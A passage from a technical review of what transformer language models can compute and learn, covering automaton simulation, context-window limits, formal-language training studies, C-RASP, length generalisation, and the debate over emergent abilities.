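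A window proportional to n² is enough for every context-sensitive language, whether or not a linear window is. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that a machine can replace guessing with a systematic search if it has the square of the original space. To find out whether an automaton can get from one configuration to another within 2^k steps, the search tries every halfway configuration. For each one, it checks the first half of the route, then reuses the same space to check the second half.

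For the automaton with 20 cells, 48 rounds of halving cover all 2.2 × 10¹⁴ configurations. The search stores one halfway configuration per round, so it needs about 1,000 cells. In general, both the number of rounds and the size of a configuration are proportional to n, so the space needed is proportional to n². But trying every halfway point in every round could take around 10⁷⁰⁰ steps for the 20-cell automaton.

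A quadratic window is also enough for every indexed language, because all indexed languages are context-sensitive, as Aho proved. Even a linear window is enough for the tables of satisfiable formulas, because the model can try the assignments one at a time.

These results depend on letting the model write as many tokens as it needs. With polynomially many tokens, it can recognise only languages in P, however long its context window. P contains all context-sensitive languages only if P = PSPACE, and all indexed languages only if P = NP.

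| Tokens written | Window | Languages recognised |
|---|---|---|
| log n | the whole text | only languages in TC0 |
| n | the whole text | all regular languages and some others, all of them context-sensitive |
| polynomial | the whole text | exactly P |
| no limit | proportional to n | exactly the deterministic context-sensitive languages |
| no limit | proportional to n² | every context-sensitive language |
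| no limit | polynomial | exactly PSPACE |

The number of tokens limits the model's time and the window limits its memory, and a computation can need much more of one than the other. Li and Wang cite Ryan Williams's 2025 theorem that a Turing machine can carry out any t-step computation in about √(t log t) space. Ignoring constant factors, a million-step computation therefore fits into about 4,500 cells, though it may then take far more steps.

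None of the rows in the table requires more parameters. The first three rows need more bits of precision for longer inputs, and the last three need a longer window.

### Bigger models need fewer tokens

Extra layers and attention heads can make the simulation much faster. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the number of tokens per step from about s to about s^(6k/K), where k is the number of tapes and K is the total number of attention heads across all layers. The window stays about as long as the tape.

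The single queue is slow because every cell has to cycle through it, including cells far from the head. The faster method splits each tape at the head into two stacks, one for each side, and spreads each stack over several queues of increasing size. The smallest queue holds the cells near the head and cycles quickly, while the large queues hold distant cells that the machine rarely uses. More heads and layers let the model handle more queues.

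Ignoring constant factors, simulating one step of a machine with two tapes and a million cells takes a million tokens when K = 12, 1,000 when K = 24 and 10 when K = 72. Li and Wang estimate that K is between 1,000 and 10,000 in modern language models. At K = 6,000, s^(6k/K) is at most 2 for a two-tape machine with up to 2⁵⁰⁰ cells.

The larger model doesn't recognise any new languages here, since its window still limits its memory. But on a benchmark with a token limit, it could finish computations that the smaller model can't.

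All these constructions use hard attention, while real models use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. A softmax model using the log method's rescaled vectors would have to multiply its scores by more than ten trillion to pick out cell 1,000 from its neighbours. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) avoids such extreme numbers by keeping the attention scores well apart, but the model's depth and width must then grow with the logarithm of the context length.

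If the model can summarise its work and continue from the summary, its size depends on the logarithm of the memory used rather than the logarithm of the running time. For the 20-cell automaton on its longest possible run, these logarithms are about 4 and 48. Brösamle and Eckstein also trained models to solve Sudoku puzzles, and what the models could learn agreed better with these results than with earlier ones that assume high precision.

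### Keeping the memory outside the window

Cui and colleagues point out that Li and Wang's theorem describes a family of models, since the window grows with the input. The theorem is still useful because it gives the required window length. It implies that a window of 256,000 tokens is enough for a tape of about that length, which is far longer than the strings in most experiments.

For longer inputs, the system needs a context manager, which makes it hard to tell whether the transformer or the manager is doing the computing. Cui and colleagues note that if the manager can run Python, the system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does, so they consider only managers that perform simple fixed operations, such as shifting the window by one token.

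Even an appending system with a two-token window can simulate a linear-bounded automaton. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) gives the construction, in which the string that passes through the window holds the tape, the state and the position of the head.

On a string of 20 symbols, moving the head left takes two trips round the string, or 40 model calls, but moving it right takes more than 7,200 calls. When the model rewrites a symbol, its input includes the next symbol but not the previous one, so information travels only left. A marker that has to move one place right must travel left almost all the way round the string, and the rules must also keep track of where it started. Li and Wang's transformer avoids this because it carries the state in its newest token.

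With one new symbol per step, the string can't grow, so the system is no more powerful than a linear-bounded automaton. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of system, the model may append several tokens before it writes a halt token. The string can then grow, which makes the system Turing-complete.

### Erasing finished work

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes two ways to keep the context as short as the memory a computation needs. One is to use a sliding window, and the other is to erase or summarise old tokens, as Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) do in *PENCIL*.

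The model writes a marker when it starts a subproblem, another between its working and its answer, and a third at the end. A fixed rule then deletes the working and the markers but keeps the answer. Subproblems can contain other subproblems, just as functions in a program can call other functions.

Yang and colleagues prove that this method can simulate a machine that takes T steps and uses S cells with a number of tokens proportional to T and a context proportional to S. The model logs the machine's steps until the text is about twice as long as a description of the current tape. It then writes out that description, and the rule deletes everything before it. With 20 cells, each description costs about 20 tokens and follows about 20 steps, so it only doubles the total. For a 400-step run, the three methods compare roughly as follows:

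| Method | Tokens written | Longest context | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of changes | 400 | 420 | grow with the run |
| One queue | 8,000 | 20 | constant |
| Log with periodic summaries | 800 | 60 | grow with the run |

Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers to use the markers. One task was to evaluate quantified Boolean formulas, which state that a formula holds for some values of certain variables and for every value of others. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any context-sensitive language. With 10 variables, erasing reduced the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649 on this task, and from 13,804 to 2,507 on satisfiability.

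The models for these two tasks had 10.6 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens. With three or four variables, the model that erased its work and the model with an ordinary chain of thought both answered every question correctly. With 10 variables, the model that erased its work still answered all 100 test questions correctly on both tasks, while the ordinary model got 73% right on quantified formulas and 50% on satisfiability, no better than guessing. But Yang and colleagues cut off any text that exceeded the window, so the ordinary model didn't have room to finish the longest problems. The comparison shows how much erasing helps when the window is small, but not whether an ordinary chain of thought would have failed in a larger one.

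### Errors over long runs

A simulation can also fail if the model writes a wrong token. A wrong token may do little harm in ordinary prose, but an automaton has no redundant information to correct it with. In the log method, one wrong move shifts the calculated head position at every later step. In a queue, the model keeps copying a wrong symbol until a later step overwrites it.

If each token has the same independent chance of being wrong and any error ruins the run, long runs require very high accuracy per token. A model that gets 99.9% of its tokens right would complete an 8,000-token run about once in 3,000 attempts. It would succeed 45% of the time at 99.99% accuracy and 92% of the time at 99.999%. The log method needs only 400 tokens for the same run, so it would succeed 96% of the time at 99.99% accuracy. However, its error rate might not stay constant, because the model has to search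 a growing text for the latest entry about a cell. For the longest possible run of the 20-cell automaton, even an error rate of one in 10¹⁶ tokens would leave a 36% chance of failure.

Errors need not be independent, though. In the queue constructions, each new token depends on only two others, so there are finitely many cases. A deterministic model that handles all of them correctly will never make a mistake, however long the run.

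Schuurmans and colleagues ran such a check on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from 2024. They translated a universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols and wrote a single prompt to make the model follow them. With deterministic decoding, the model applied every rule correctly. The result relies on an outside program that gives the model two symbols at a time, so the model never has to find its place in a long text. The result also requires the model to give the same output whenever it receives the same two symbols.

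The *PENCIL* experiments provide some evidence about longer texts. On quantified formulas with 10 variables, where a full record could exceed 150,000 tokens, 100% of the model's steps matched the reference algorithm. On satisfiability with 10 variables, only 83% of the steps matched, yet every answer was correct. A search can still reach the right answer if it tries assignments in a different order or repeats some of its work. A simulation of an automaton has to follow the automaton's rules at every step, so an 83% match would be a much worse result there.

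Model size also mattered in these experiments. On the smallest version of a logic puzzle, models with at least 3.15 million parameters did well when they could erase their work, even with short windows. Without erasing, a model needed both more parameters and a longer window to do as well. Much smaller models failed with or without erasing. Li and Wang's simulation needs only one layer with one head, but they chose the weights by hand.

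## Training studies across the grammar classes

Unlike Li and Wang's simulator, a real model has to learn its weights from examples, and any finite set of examples fits many rules. A model trained on strings of up to 40 symbols might learn the rule that generated them, or another rule that agrees with it only up to that length. Researchers tell the two apart by testing the model on longer strings, which is called a test of length generalisation.

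### Fifteen tasks and five architectures

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) established the usual design for this kind of study in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks from different levels of the grammar hierarchy, using strings of 1 to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Each task asks for an output, such as the input string in reverse. The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best of at least ten runs. A score of 90% counts as solving the task. Guessing scores 50% on most tasks and 20% on those with five possible symbols.

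The study compared the transformer with four recurrent networks. The simplest, the RNN, has only a fixed-size state. The LSTM adds memory cells that can work as counters. The Stack-RNN and the Tape-RNN are RNNs with an external memory.

An ordinary stack either pushes or pops, but training by gradients needs operations that can change gradually. The Stack-RNN therefore takes a weighted mixture of pushing, popping and doing nothing. Suppose its stack holds a 5 above a 3, and the network pushes an 8 with weight 0.7, does nothing with weight 0.2 and pops with weight 0.1. The new top is 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.9. If training moves the weights close to 0 and 1, the mixture behaves like an ordinary stack. The Tape-RNN mixes five operations in the same way. It can write and stay put, write and move one cell left or right, or jump left or right by the length of the input.

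These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Task | Level | RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether the first and last letters match | regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Follow steps round a ring of five places | regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Reverse a string | context-free | 62 | 61 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Do arithmetic with brackets, modulo 5 | context-free | 41 | 59 | 96 | 95 | 33 |
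| Write a string twice | context-sensitive | 50 | 58 | 53 | 100 | 53 |
| Add two binary numbers | context-sensitive | 50 | 56 | 53 | 100 | 54 |
| Multiply two binary numbers | context-sensitive | 50 | 53 | 53 | 59 | 52 |
| Sort a string of digits | context-sensitive | 28 | 99 | 78 | 71 | 92 |

The recurrent networks' results roughly followed the hierarchy. The RNN solved only the regular tasks, the Stack-RNN also solved three of the four context-free tasks, and the Tape-RNN solved four of the seven context-sensitive tasks. The transformer solved only one regular task and one context-sensitive task.

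Delétang and colleagues inspected the Stack-RNN and found that it reversed strings by the textbook method, pushing every symbol until the input ended and then popping them all. At each step it needed only the current symbol and the top of the stack, which look the same after 400 symbols as after 40. The Tape-RNN succeeded partly because its design includes a jump of exactly the input's length, which lets it return to the start of a string it has copied. It was also less reliable than its best scores suggest. On a task that required filling in one hidden symbol in a doubled string, its best run scored 100%, but the average was 66%.

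One of the transformer's two problems with longer strings was that they used position codes absent from its training. At length 50, the vectors after its first layer still resembled those at length 40, but at length 150 they looked completely different. The problem remained under all five ways of handling position that were tried, including leaving out position codes.

The other problem appeared in the ring task, where the transformer learned to count the steps in each direction. Attention represents each count as a fraction of the string's length, so one extra step changes the value by 1/20 in a string of 20 symbols but by only 1/500 in a string of 500. The model's vectors for the five possible answers formed separate clusters at length 20 and merged as the strings grew.

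In these experiments the transformer produced its whole output in a single pass. Delétang and colleagues also trained transformers that produce one symbol at a time and take their earlier output as input. Their best score for writing a string twice rose from 53% to 100%, while the score for sorting fell from 92% to 40%. A task's level in the hierarchy is the same in both set-ups, so it cannot explain either change.

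### More layers and more training

Delétang and colleagues then repeated the tasks with transformers of 5 to 25 layers, training them for 100,000 to 10 million steps. With 128 strings per step, the longest runs used about 1.3 billion strings. These are four of the results, in percent:

| Task | 5 layers, 100,000 steps | 5 layers, 10 million steps | 25 layers, 100,000 steps | 25 layers, 10 million steps |
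|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether the first and last letters match | 90 | 98 | 50 | 50 |
| Reverse a string | 62 | 57 | 57 | 50 |
| Write a string twice | 53 | 52 | 54 | 50 |
| Sort a string of digits | 91 | 84 | 88 | 65 |

Increasing depth or data did not help much on any of the 15 tasks, and increasing both often made performance worse. The paper concludes that the grammar hierarchy "implies a hard limit on scaling laws".

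The results are too weak to support that conclusion. A 25-layer transformer can do anything a 5-layer one can, because the extra layers can pass the vectors on unchanged. Yet the 25-layer models did no better than guessing at comparing two letters, a task the 5-layer models could do. The failure must have come from training rather than a limit on what the models could compute. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that suitable weights may exist that their training did not find.

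The additional strings, like the others, had no more than 40 symbols. A separate test suggests that the length of the training strings matters more than their number. The Stack-RNN did not learn to reverse strings when trained only on strings of fewer than ten symbols, which it apparently memorised, but it learned the general method from longer ones.

### Recognising strings instead of transforming them

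The grammar hierarchy classifies languages by the machine needed to recognise them, whereas Delétang's team classified tasks by the machine needed to produce an output. These classifications can differ. In string reversal, for example, any string can be an input or an output, so the input and output languages are both regular, but computing the output from the input needs a stack. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* that the earlier results therefore describe a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well than the hierarchy of languages.

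The earlier study avoided yes-or-no questions because there is no general way to choose a finite set of wrong strings for training. Random strings are usually so unlike the correct ones that a model can reject them without learning the rule. Butoi and colleagues therefore draw half of their wrong strings at random and make the other half by inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols in correct strings. They then check that each result is outside the language.

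They trained RNNs, LSTMs and transformers on 18 languages, many of them counterparts of the earlier tasks. Each network had five layers and about 64,000 parameters, trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and was tested on strings of up to 500. One set of experiments shows what a network tends to learn by itself, because the strings used to decide when to stop training also had at most 40 symbols. The other set used strings of up to 80 symbols for that decision, which favours networks that also work on longer strings and so gives a better idea of what each architecture can learn.

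The new method changed several results. For matching first and last letters, the RNN and LSTM were perfect in every run of the earlier study, while the transformer averaged 68%. As recognisers, the transformer averaged 99%, the LSTM 83% and the RNN 60%. For sorting, the LSTM and transformer had scored highest in the earlier study, but the RNN now did. No network fully solved the ring task, because all of them accepted some strings that had the right format but the wrong final position.

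Even with the longer validation strings, the only languages any network recognised perfectly were regular ones and one context-free language, the strings with more 1s than 0s. The transformer recognised fewer languages perfectly than the RNN or the LSTM. It scored only 82% on two kinds of brackets nested at most three deep, although Yao and colleagues had constructed a transformer that recognises this language at every length.

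Scores on the harder languages are much higher than in the earlier study, but they are weaker evidence of learning than they appear. On strings of the form w#w, the transformer's best score was 86%, and the RNN and LSTM both reached 95%. A finite automaton could also get about 95% without comparing the two halves, by accepting any string with exactly one # and an odd length. This rule accepts every correct string, which is half the test. Another quarter consists of random strings, which the automaton usually rejects because they rarely contain exactly one #. In the last quarter, inserting or deleting one symbol makes the length even, so the automaton errs mainly when an edit swaps a 0 and a 1. Such swaps make up roughly a sixth of single edits, or about 4% of the whole test.

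Butoi and colleagues also varied the size of the networks on 16 of the languages, comparing about 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 parameters. These are the transformer's best scores on five of them, in percent:

| Language | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w#w | 76 | 80 | 85 |
| Correct binary multiplications | 80 | 82 | 92 |
| A string followed by its reverse, with no marker between | 63 | 63 | 63 |
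| Brackets nested at most three deep | 73 | 80 | 79 |
| A doubled string with one symbol hidden | 83 | 86 | 77 |

Across all three architectures, a larger network beat the best score from the main experiment by more than one point in only two cases. The paper attributes the networks' limitations to their architecture rather than their size. However, the sizes span only a fourfold range, and the networks grew in width while staying five layers deep. In the experiments on swaps, extra width helped far less than extra depth. The transformer improved steadily on w#w as it grew, but even the largest model scored well below what the finite automaton could.

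### Copying, crossing and counting

Both studies label a language or task "context-sensitive" if it lies above context-free, so the label covers everything from w#w, which a linear indexed grammar generates, to the hardest context-sensitive languages. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages*, looked more closely at this range by training transformers and LSTMs on 11 languages. They grouped the languages into families so that they could compare each mildly context-sensitive language with simpler and harder relatives.

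Two of the languages, www and aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿeⁿ, are too complex for linear indexed grammars but not for indexed grammars. Although the study places them in a broader version of the mildly context-sensitive class, they also serve as a small test of the indexed class.

The transformers had one or two layers and a width of 16 to 64. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld chose the size that worked best for each language and did not compare the effects of size.

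For the copying languages, the models trained on every length of w up to 11 and faced test strings with a w of 12 and then 13 letters. For the languages made of runs of letters, training used runs of up to 50, and the two harder tests used runs of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. For strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, training used up to four of each letter, followed by tests with five and six. The scores are percentages:

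| Language | Transformer, training lengths | Transformer, first longer test | Transformer, second longer test | LSTM, second longer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ww | 99.5 | 51 | 50 | 90 |
| www | 99.5 | 51 | 51 | 88 |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿdᵐ | 100 | 92 | 27 | 81 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 100 | 100 | 36 | 100 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿeⁿ | 100 | 85 | 3 | 100 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 100 | 66 | 46 | 49 |

The transformers matched the LSTMs within the training lengths and usually did worse beyond them. On the copying languages, their accuracy fell to chance when w was one letter longer than in training. They did much better on languages made of runs of letters, even though the training set for aⁿbⁿcⁿ contained only 40 strings. The table's results for those languages come from transformers without position codes. With position codes, accuracy on aⁿbᵐcⁿdᵐ fell to 7% in the first test on longer strings and 0% in the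 second.

The LSTM's scores on copying are less impressive than they look. The wrong strings were random, so their parts differed at about half of all positions. A model that compared just four letters of w with their counterparts would accept every correct string and only one wrong string in 16, and so score 97%. Deliberate near misses, like those of Butoi's team, would be a much harder test.

The transformers did learn sensible methods for the lengths they trained on. On ww, for correct strings, one attention head's strongest attention fell on a letter's partner in the other half 93% of the time. For the language with equal numbers of letters, Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld trained a small network to predict the running count of each letter from the transformer's vectors. Its mean squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.33 when they shuffled the counts it had to predict, so the transformer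 had probably stored the counts.

Grammar class explained little about which languages the transformer generalised on. It fell to about 50% on www, ww and context-free palindromes, although these belong to three different classes. The languages it handled were those it could check by counting, aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. It coped with runs twice as long as those in training for both, even though only aⁿbⁿ is context-free.

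### Programs that only count

C-RASP is a small programming language that turns this observation into a theory. Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced it in 2024 as a model of what transformers can compute. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can work out true-or-false facts and keep running totals of how often each fact has been true so far. It can also add, subtract and compare the totals. Every program has a fixed number of lines and no loops. This one recognises aⁿbⁿcⁿ:

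```
A, B, C = number of a's, b's and c's so far
wrong   = this letter is an a and B + C > 0,
          or this letter is a b and C > 0
W       = number of wrong positions so far
accept if A = B, B = C and W = 0 at the last letter
```

The version for five letters needs two more totals and a few more comparisons.

No such program can recognise w#w, because when it reaches the #, its only record of the first w is its totals. Suppose it keeps ten totals and w is a binary string of 100 letters. Each total is between 0 and 100, so there are about 10²⁰ possible combinations of totals but about 10³⁰ possible strings. Some different strings must therefore produce the same totals, and the program cannot distinguish them. Adding more totals doesn't solve this, because the same problem occurs with longer strings. Some versions of C-RASP can also look back a fixed distance, but this doesn't help when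 w is longer than that distance.

These programs also can't recognise the standard indexed language a^(2^n). As a string of a's grows, each fact eventually stays true or stays false, so each total either stops growing or goes up by one with every letter. Every comparison between totals then settles on one answer, so the program accepts all sufficiently long strings or rejects all of them. But a^(2^n) always includes some longer strings and excludes others. Versions with position information can also recognise lengths that follow a repeating pattern, but powers of two don't follow one because the gaps between them keep growing.

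A log-precision transformer can recognise a^(2^n) in a single pass, but the theory of learning predicts that a transformer trained on short strings of this language will fail on longer ones. None of the three training studies included this language or the tables of satisfiable formulas, so they did not test this prediction.

### When a counting rule generalises

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect generalisation on tasks that have a C-RASP program. It describes an idealised learner that, for each n, considers the transformers with a window of n tokens that give the right answer on every string of up to n/2 symbols, and picks one that is close to the simplest. More layers, more attention heads, more bits, larger weights and position-based attention over long distances all count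 against simplicity.

If the task has a C-RASP program, then once the training strings are long enough, every transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs that fit in its window. This is because transformers below a given level of complexity can carry out only finitely many algorithms. As the training strings get longer, each wrong algorithm eventually makes a mistake on one of them, and the learner discards it.

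In this result, scaling up rules out wrong algorithms only if the training strings get longer. The learner is already given every string up to its training length, so more strings of the same lengths would add no information. It can also use any width, but a wider model could still learn a wrong algorithm.

Ordinary training differs from this learner, and the theorem does not specify how long the strings must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that no algorithm can compute the necessary length for every C-RASP program. It still describes the framework as the most predictive known account of length generalisation.

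The results for runs of letters fit this account reasonably well. All of those languages have C-RASP programs, and transformers without position codes handled most strings up to twice the training length but failed at three times. The language with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's fits badly. Its program only has to check that the three counts are equal, yet the transformer's score fell to 66 when the strings grew from 12 letters to 15. But the models tested on this language used position codes and unmasked attention, while C-RASP describes masked transformers, and 12 letters may be too few to learn the rule from.

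Broader tests support the theory. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that Huang's team tested a range of algorithmic problems and formal languages, using a version of C-RASP with some position information. The trained transformers generalised to longer inputs on the problems that have a program in this version of C-RASP and failed on the rest. Membership in TC0 is a much cruder guide, since transformers fail to generalise on many tasks inside TC0.

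*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) offers a sharper test. It determines which regular languages have C-RASP programs and compares two that look almost identical. One contains all strings made from the blocks ab and bbaa, and the other all strings from ab and aabb.

The difference is clear if each a is counted as a step up and each b as a step down. In the first language, ab goes above the starting level and bbaa goes below it, so a program can tell how much of a bbaa block it has read from running totals of the steps below the start. In the second language, both blocks go above the start. An a is allowed at level one if the string has just come up from the start, but not if it has just come down from level two, as it has after the first b in aababb. To reject that string, a program must know which of these two moves happened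 last, and it cannot tell this from totals when any number of ab blocks may have come before.

Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 150 generalised far better on the first language than on the second. Yang and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for deciding whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program. Across a broad set of regular languages, its results predicted length generalisation better than earlier classifications.

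*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) extends the same approach with C*-RASP, whose guarantees also cover vocabularies that grow during training. These guarantees still depend on an idealised learner.

### Adding a stack to learn English syntax

Counting works poorly for sentences with nested clauses. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) tests whether a stack makes networks more likely to learn rules based on sentence structure when simpler rules fit the training data equally well.

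One of the tasks is turning statements into questions, such as "My dog does bark" into "Does my dog bark?" Two rules fit this example. The first moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the second moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause. For a sentence such as "The dogs that do bark don't scare my cat," the first rule gives "Do the dogs that bark don't scare my cat?", and the second gives the correct question, "Don't the dogs that do bark scare my cat?"

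The networks trained on 100,000 examples from a small artificial grammar of English, all of which fit both rules, and were tested on 10,000 sentences on which the rules disagree. Earlier studies found that standard networks favour the structural rule only if they receive explicit information about syntax, pretrain on enormous amounts of text, or keep training long after performance on ordinary validation data stops improving.

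DuSell and Cotterell compared RNNs, LSTMs and transformers with two kinds of stack. One was the mixed stack used in the Stack-RNN. The other, developed by DuSell and Chiang, simulates a nondeterministic pushdown automaton. At each step, it weights every sequence of pushes, pops and replacements that the automaton could have made so far, then averages the items that those sequences would leave on top. It uses dynamic programming to compute this average without listing the sequences. The stack can therefore represent several parses of a sentence at once.

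Transformers with this second stack generalised best on questions. Some of the stack-augmented networks often moved the correct verb, and got the entire question right up to 32% of the time, without any of the special conditions that standard networks had needed. Adding a different kind of memory made these networks clearly favour the structural rule, though they were far from mastering it.

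## Sudden gains with more data in a context-sensitive toy language

More data did little for most models in those training studies. But in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on an artificial language, and its scores rose in sudden jumps as it trained on more sentences. The paper calls the language context-sensitive, so the jumps could look like the model moving up through the grammar classes.

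### A grammar with restrictions on which words fit

A context-free grammar first produces a pattern of parts of speech, such as adjective, subject, adverb, verb, preposition, adjective, object. A second procedure fills in the words and obeys restrictions on which ones can occur together. In English terms, the pattern can become "Tall man slowly walked to short building" but not "Tall telephone slowly walked to short building". The real vocabulary consists of numbered labels, so a typical sentence looks like this:

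```
eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496
```

It has roughly the shape of "Old lawyers are very stoic".

The standard version has 900 entities, which serve as subjects and objects, and 18,000 properties. Both are split equally among ten classes. Every property is valid for every entity in its class, but the training sentences pair each entity with only a random 15% of its valid properties. To get the rest right, the model has to infer which words share a class. Separate restrictions determine which subjects and objects each of the 200 verbs can take.

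In 80% of the training examples, the task was to write any valid sentence. In another 10%, it was to put a shuffled sentence back in order, and in the remaining 10%, it was to write a sentence containing given words.

The transformer had two layers with two attention heads each and a width of 128. Each training step used 128 new sentences, and training ran for up to 100,000 steps. The model's size was fixed, so the experiment scaled only the data.

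### Three phases of learning

| Training steps | Sentences seen | What the model began to get right |
|---|---|---|
| about 100 | 13,000 | the grammar |
| about 1,000 | 130,000 | which subjects and objects fit each verb |
| about 10,000 | 1.3 million | which descriptions fit each entity |

While learning the grammar, the model began to put more words in the right places when unscrambling, but it remained poor at both narrower tasks. The clearest jump was in its score on verbs, which went from almost zero to almost perfect at about 1,000 steps. Soon afterwards, it suddenly improved at unscrambling and at writing with given words. Most of the gain in unscrambling came from sentences that require only grammar and verbs.

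Descriptions were still right only slightly more often than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. After about 10,000 steps, the score began to rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and it reached 30–35%. This change of slope was much less abrupt than the jump on verbs.

Lubana and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain the final scores. By step 10,000 the model had seen about 320,000 sentences that describe an entity. If it needed four examples to memorise a pair, it could have memorised at most 80,000 of the 1.62 million valid pairs, or 5%. Adding 10% for guessing gives 15%, close to the score at that point. By the same formula, a model that had memorised every pair in the training data would score only 25%. The later scores therefore suggest that the model had inferred pairs it had never seen.

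### Links that join into a cluster

To explain this, Lubana and colleagues draw on percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join up into one large network. Suppose the training sentences have contained the pairs marked 1:

| | walk | stoic | ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No sentence has described a lawyer as stoic. But lawyers walk, men also walk, and men can be stoic, so a path of three links connects "lawyer" to "stoic". If D is the table written as a matrix, DDᵀD counts the three-link paths between each entity and each property. Its entry for "lawyer" and "stoic" is 1. No path of any length connects "lawyer" to "ring".

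In the standard language, each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Suppose the model has seen each possible pair with probability p. A link that leads to an entity then continues along about 1,800p further links, and each of those leads to a property with about 90p more. Every two steps therefore multiply the number of links by 1,800p × 90p. If this product is below 1, the clusters stay small. Above 1, a single cluster can spread through much of the class. The threshold is

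p = 1/√(90 × 1,800) ≈ 0.0025

or about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

More generally, the number of pairs needed grows with the square root of the product of the number of entities and the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues predicted that the number of training steps before the model starts to generalise would grow in the same way. They varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, and dividing the number of steps by the square root of the number of properties made the curves for descriptions line up. The curves for unscrambling lined up only with an exponent of 1.5 instead of 0.5, and the theory does not explain why.

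The theory also fails to predict when the change happens. All ten classes together need about 4,000 pairs, and at about 32 descriptive sentences per step the model sees that many in 125 steps, but the change happens at 10,000. Counting only pairs that have appeared at least four times moves the predicted threshold to about 7,300 steps, much closer to 10,000. But doubling the number of properties would then delay the change by a factor of 1.8, whereas the square-root rule predicts 1.4. Percolation is a plausible account of how seen pairs let a model infer unseen ones, but the match with the square-root rule is weaker evidence for it than it looks, particularly because the number of properties varies less than threefold.

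### Three ways to read a jump

A sudden gain could mean that the model has entered a new computational class, can solve longer inputs, or has replaced memorised cases with a general rule.

The sudden gains cannot mean that the transformer reached a new class of computation, because the language is regular. Sentences have at most 75 words from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many of them. The language would be regular even without the length limit, because the grammar only joins subjects and verb phrases into lists and never nests one clause inside another. A finite automaton could check a sentence by tracking its place in the pattern and which words it has read, although it would need an enormous number of states. The language is context-sensitive only in the everyday sense that some words restrict others. The transformer also had the same number of layers, width and precision throughout,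 so the set of functions it could express never changed.

A model's performance can jump because it becomes able to solve longer inputs, even if it has learned no new method. Errors add up over a long task, so raising the model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% extends the longest task it completes at least half the time from 6 steps to 68.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a jump that fits this pattern in a test of 19 language models. Scores were near zero for models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and rose sharply above that. A trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every intermediate step but not at the last one. In one set of problems the last step was a simple division, so the paper suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps. The percolation study doesn't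 test this explanation because its sentences did not get longer during training.

The descriptions best fit a general rule replacing memorised cases. But this rule generalises to new pairs of words, whereas recognising a non-regular language requires a rule that works on strings of any length. A model could learn every word class perfectly and still fail on aⁿbⁿ strings slightly longer than those it was trained on.

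### The dispute over emergent abilities

Sudden gains became a major topic after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA at 68 billion.

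Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created the jumps. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for each correct digit, scores for the same answers improved smoothly with model size. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can hide gradual progress. Wei's defence, reported in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), is that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Recognising a formal language is similar, since a string is either in the language or not. But if a jump in exact scores comes from steadily improving steps, the jump shows only that the model can handle longer inputs.

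Later work found that the scoring method explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous scores on two multiple-choice tests, and the models still improved suddenly once their training loss fell below a threshold. The percolation study also found sudden drops in loss.

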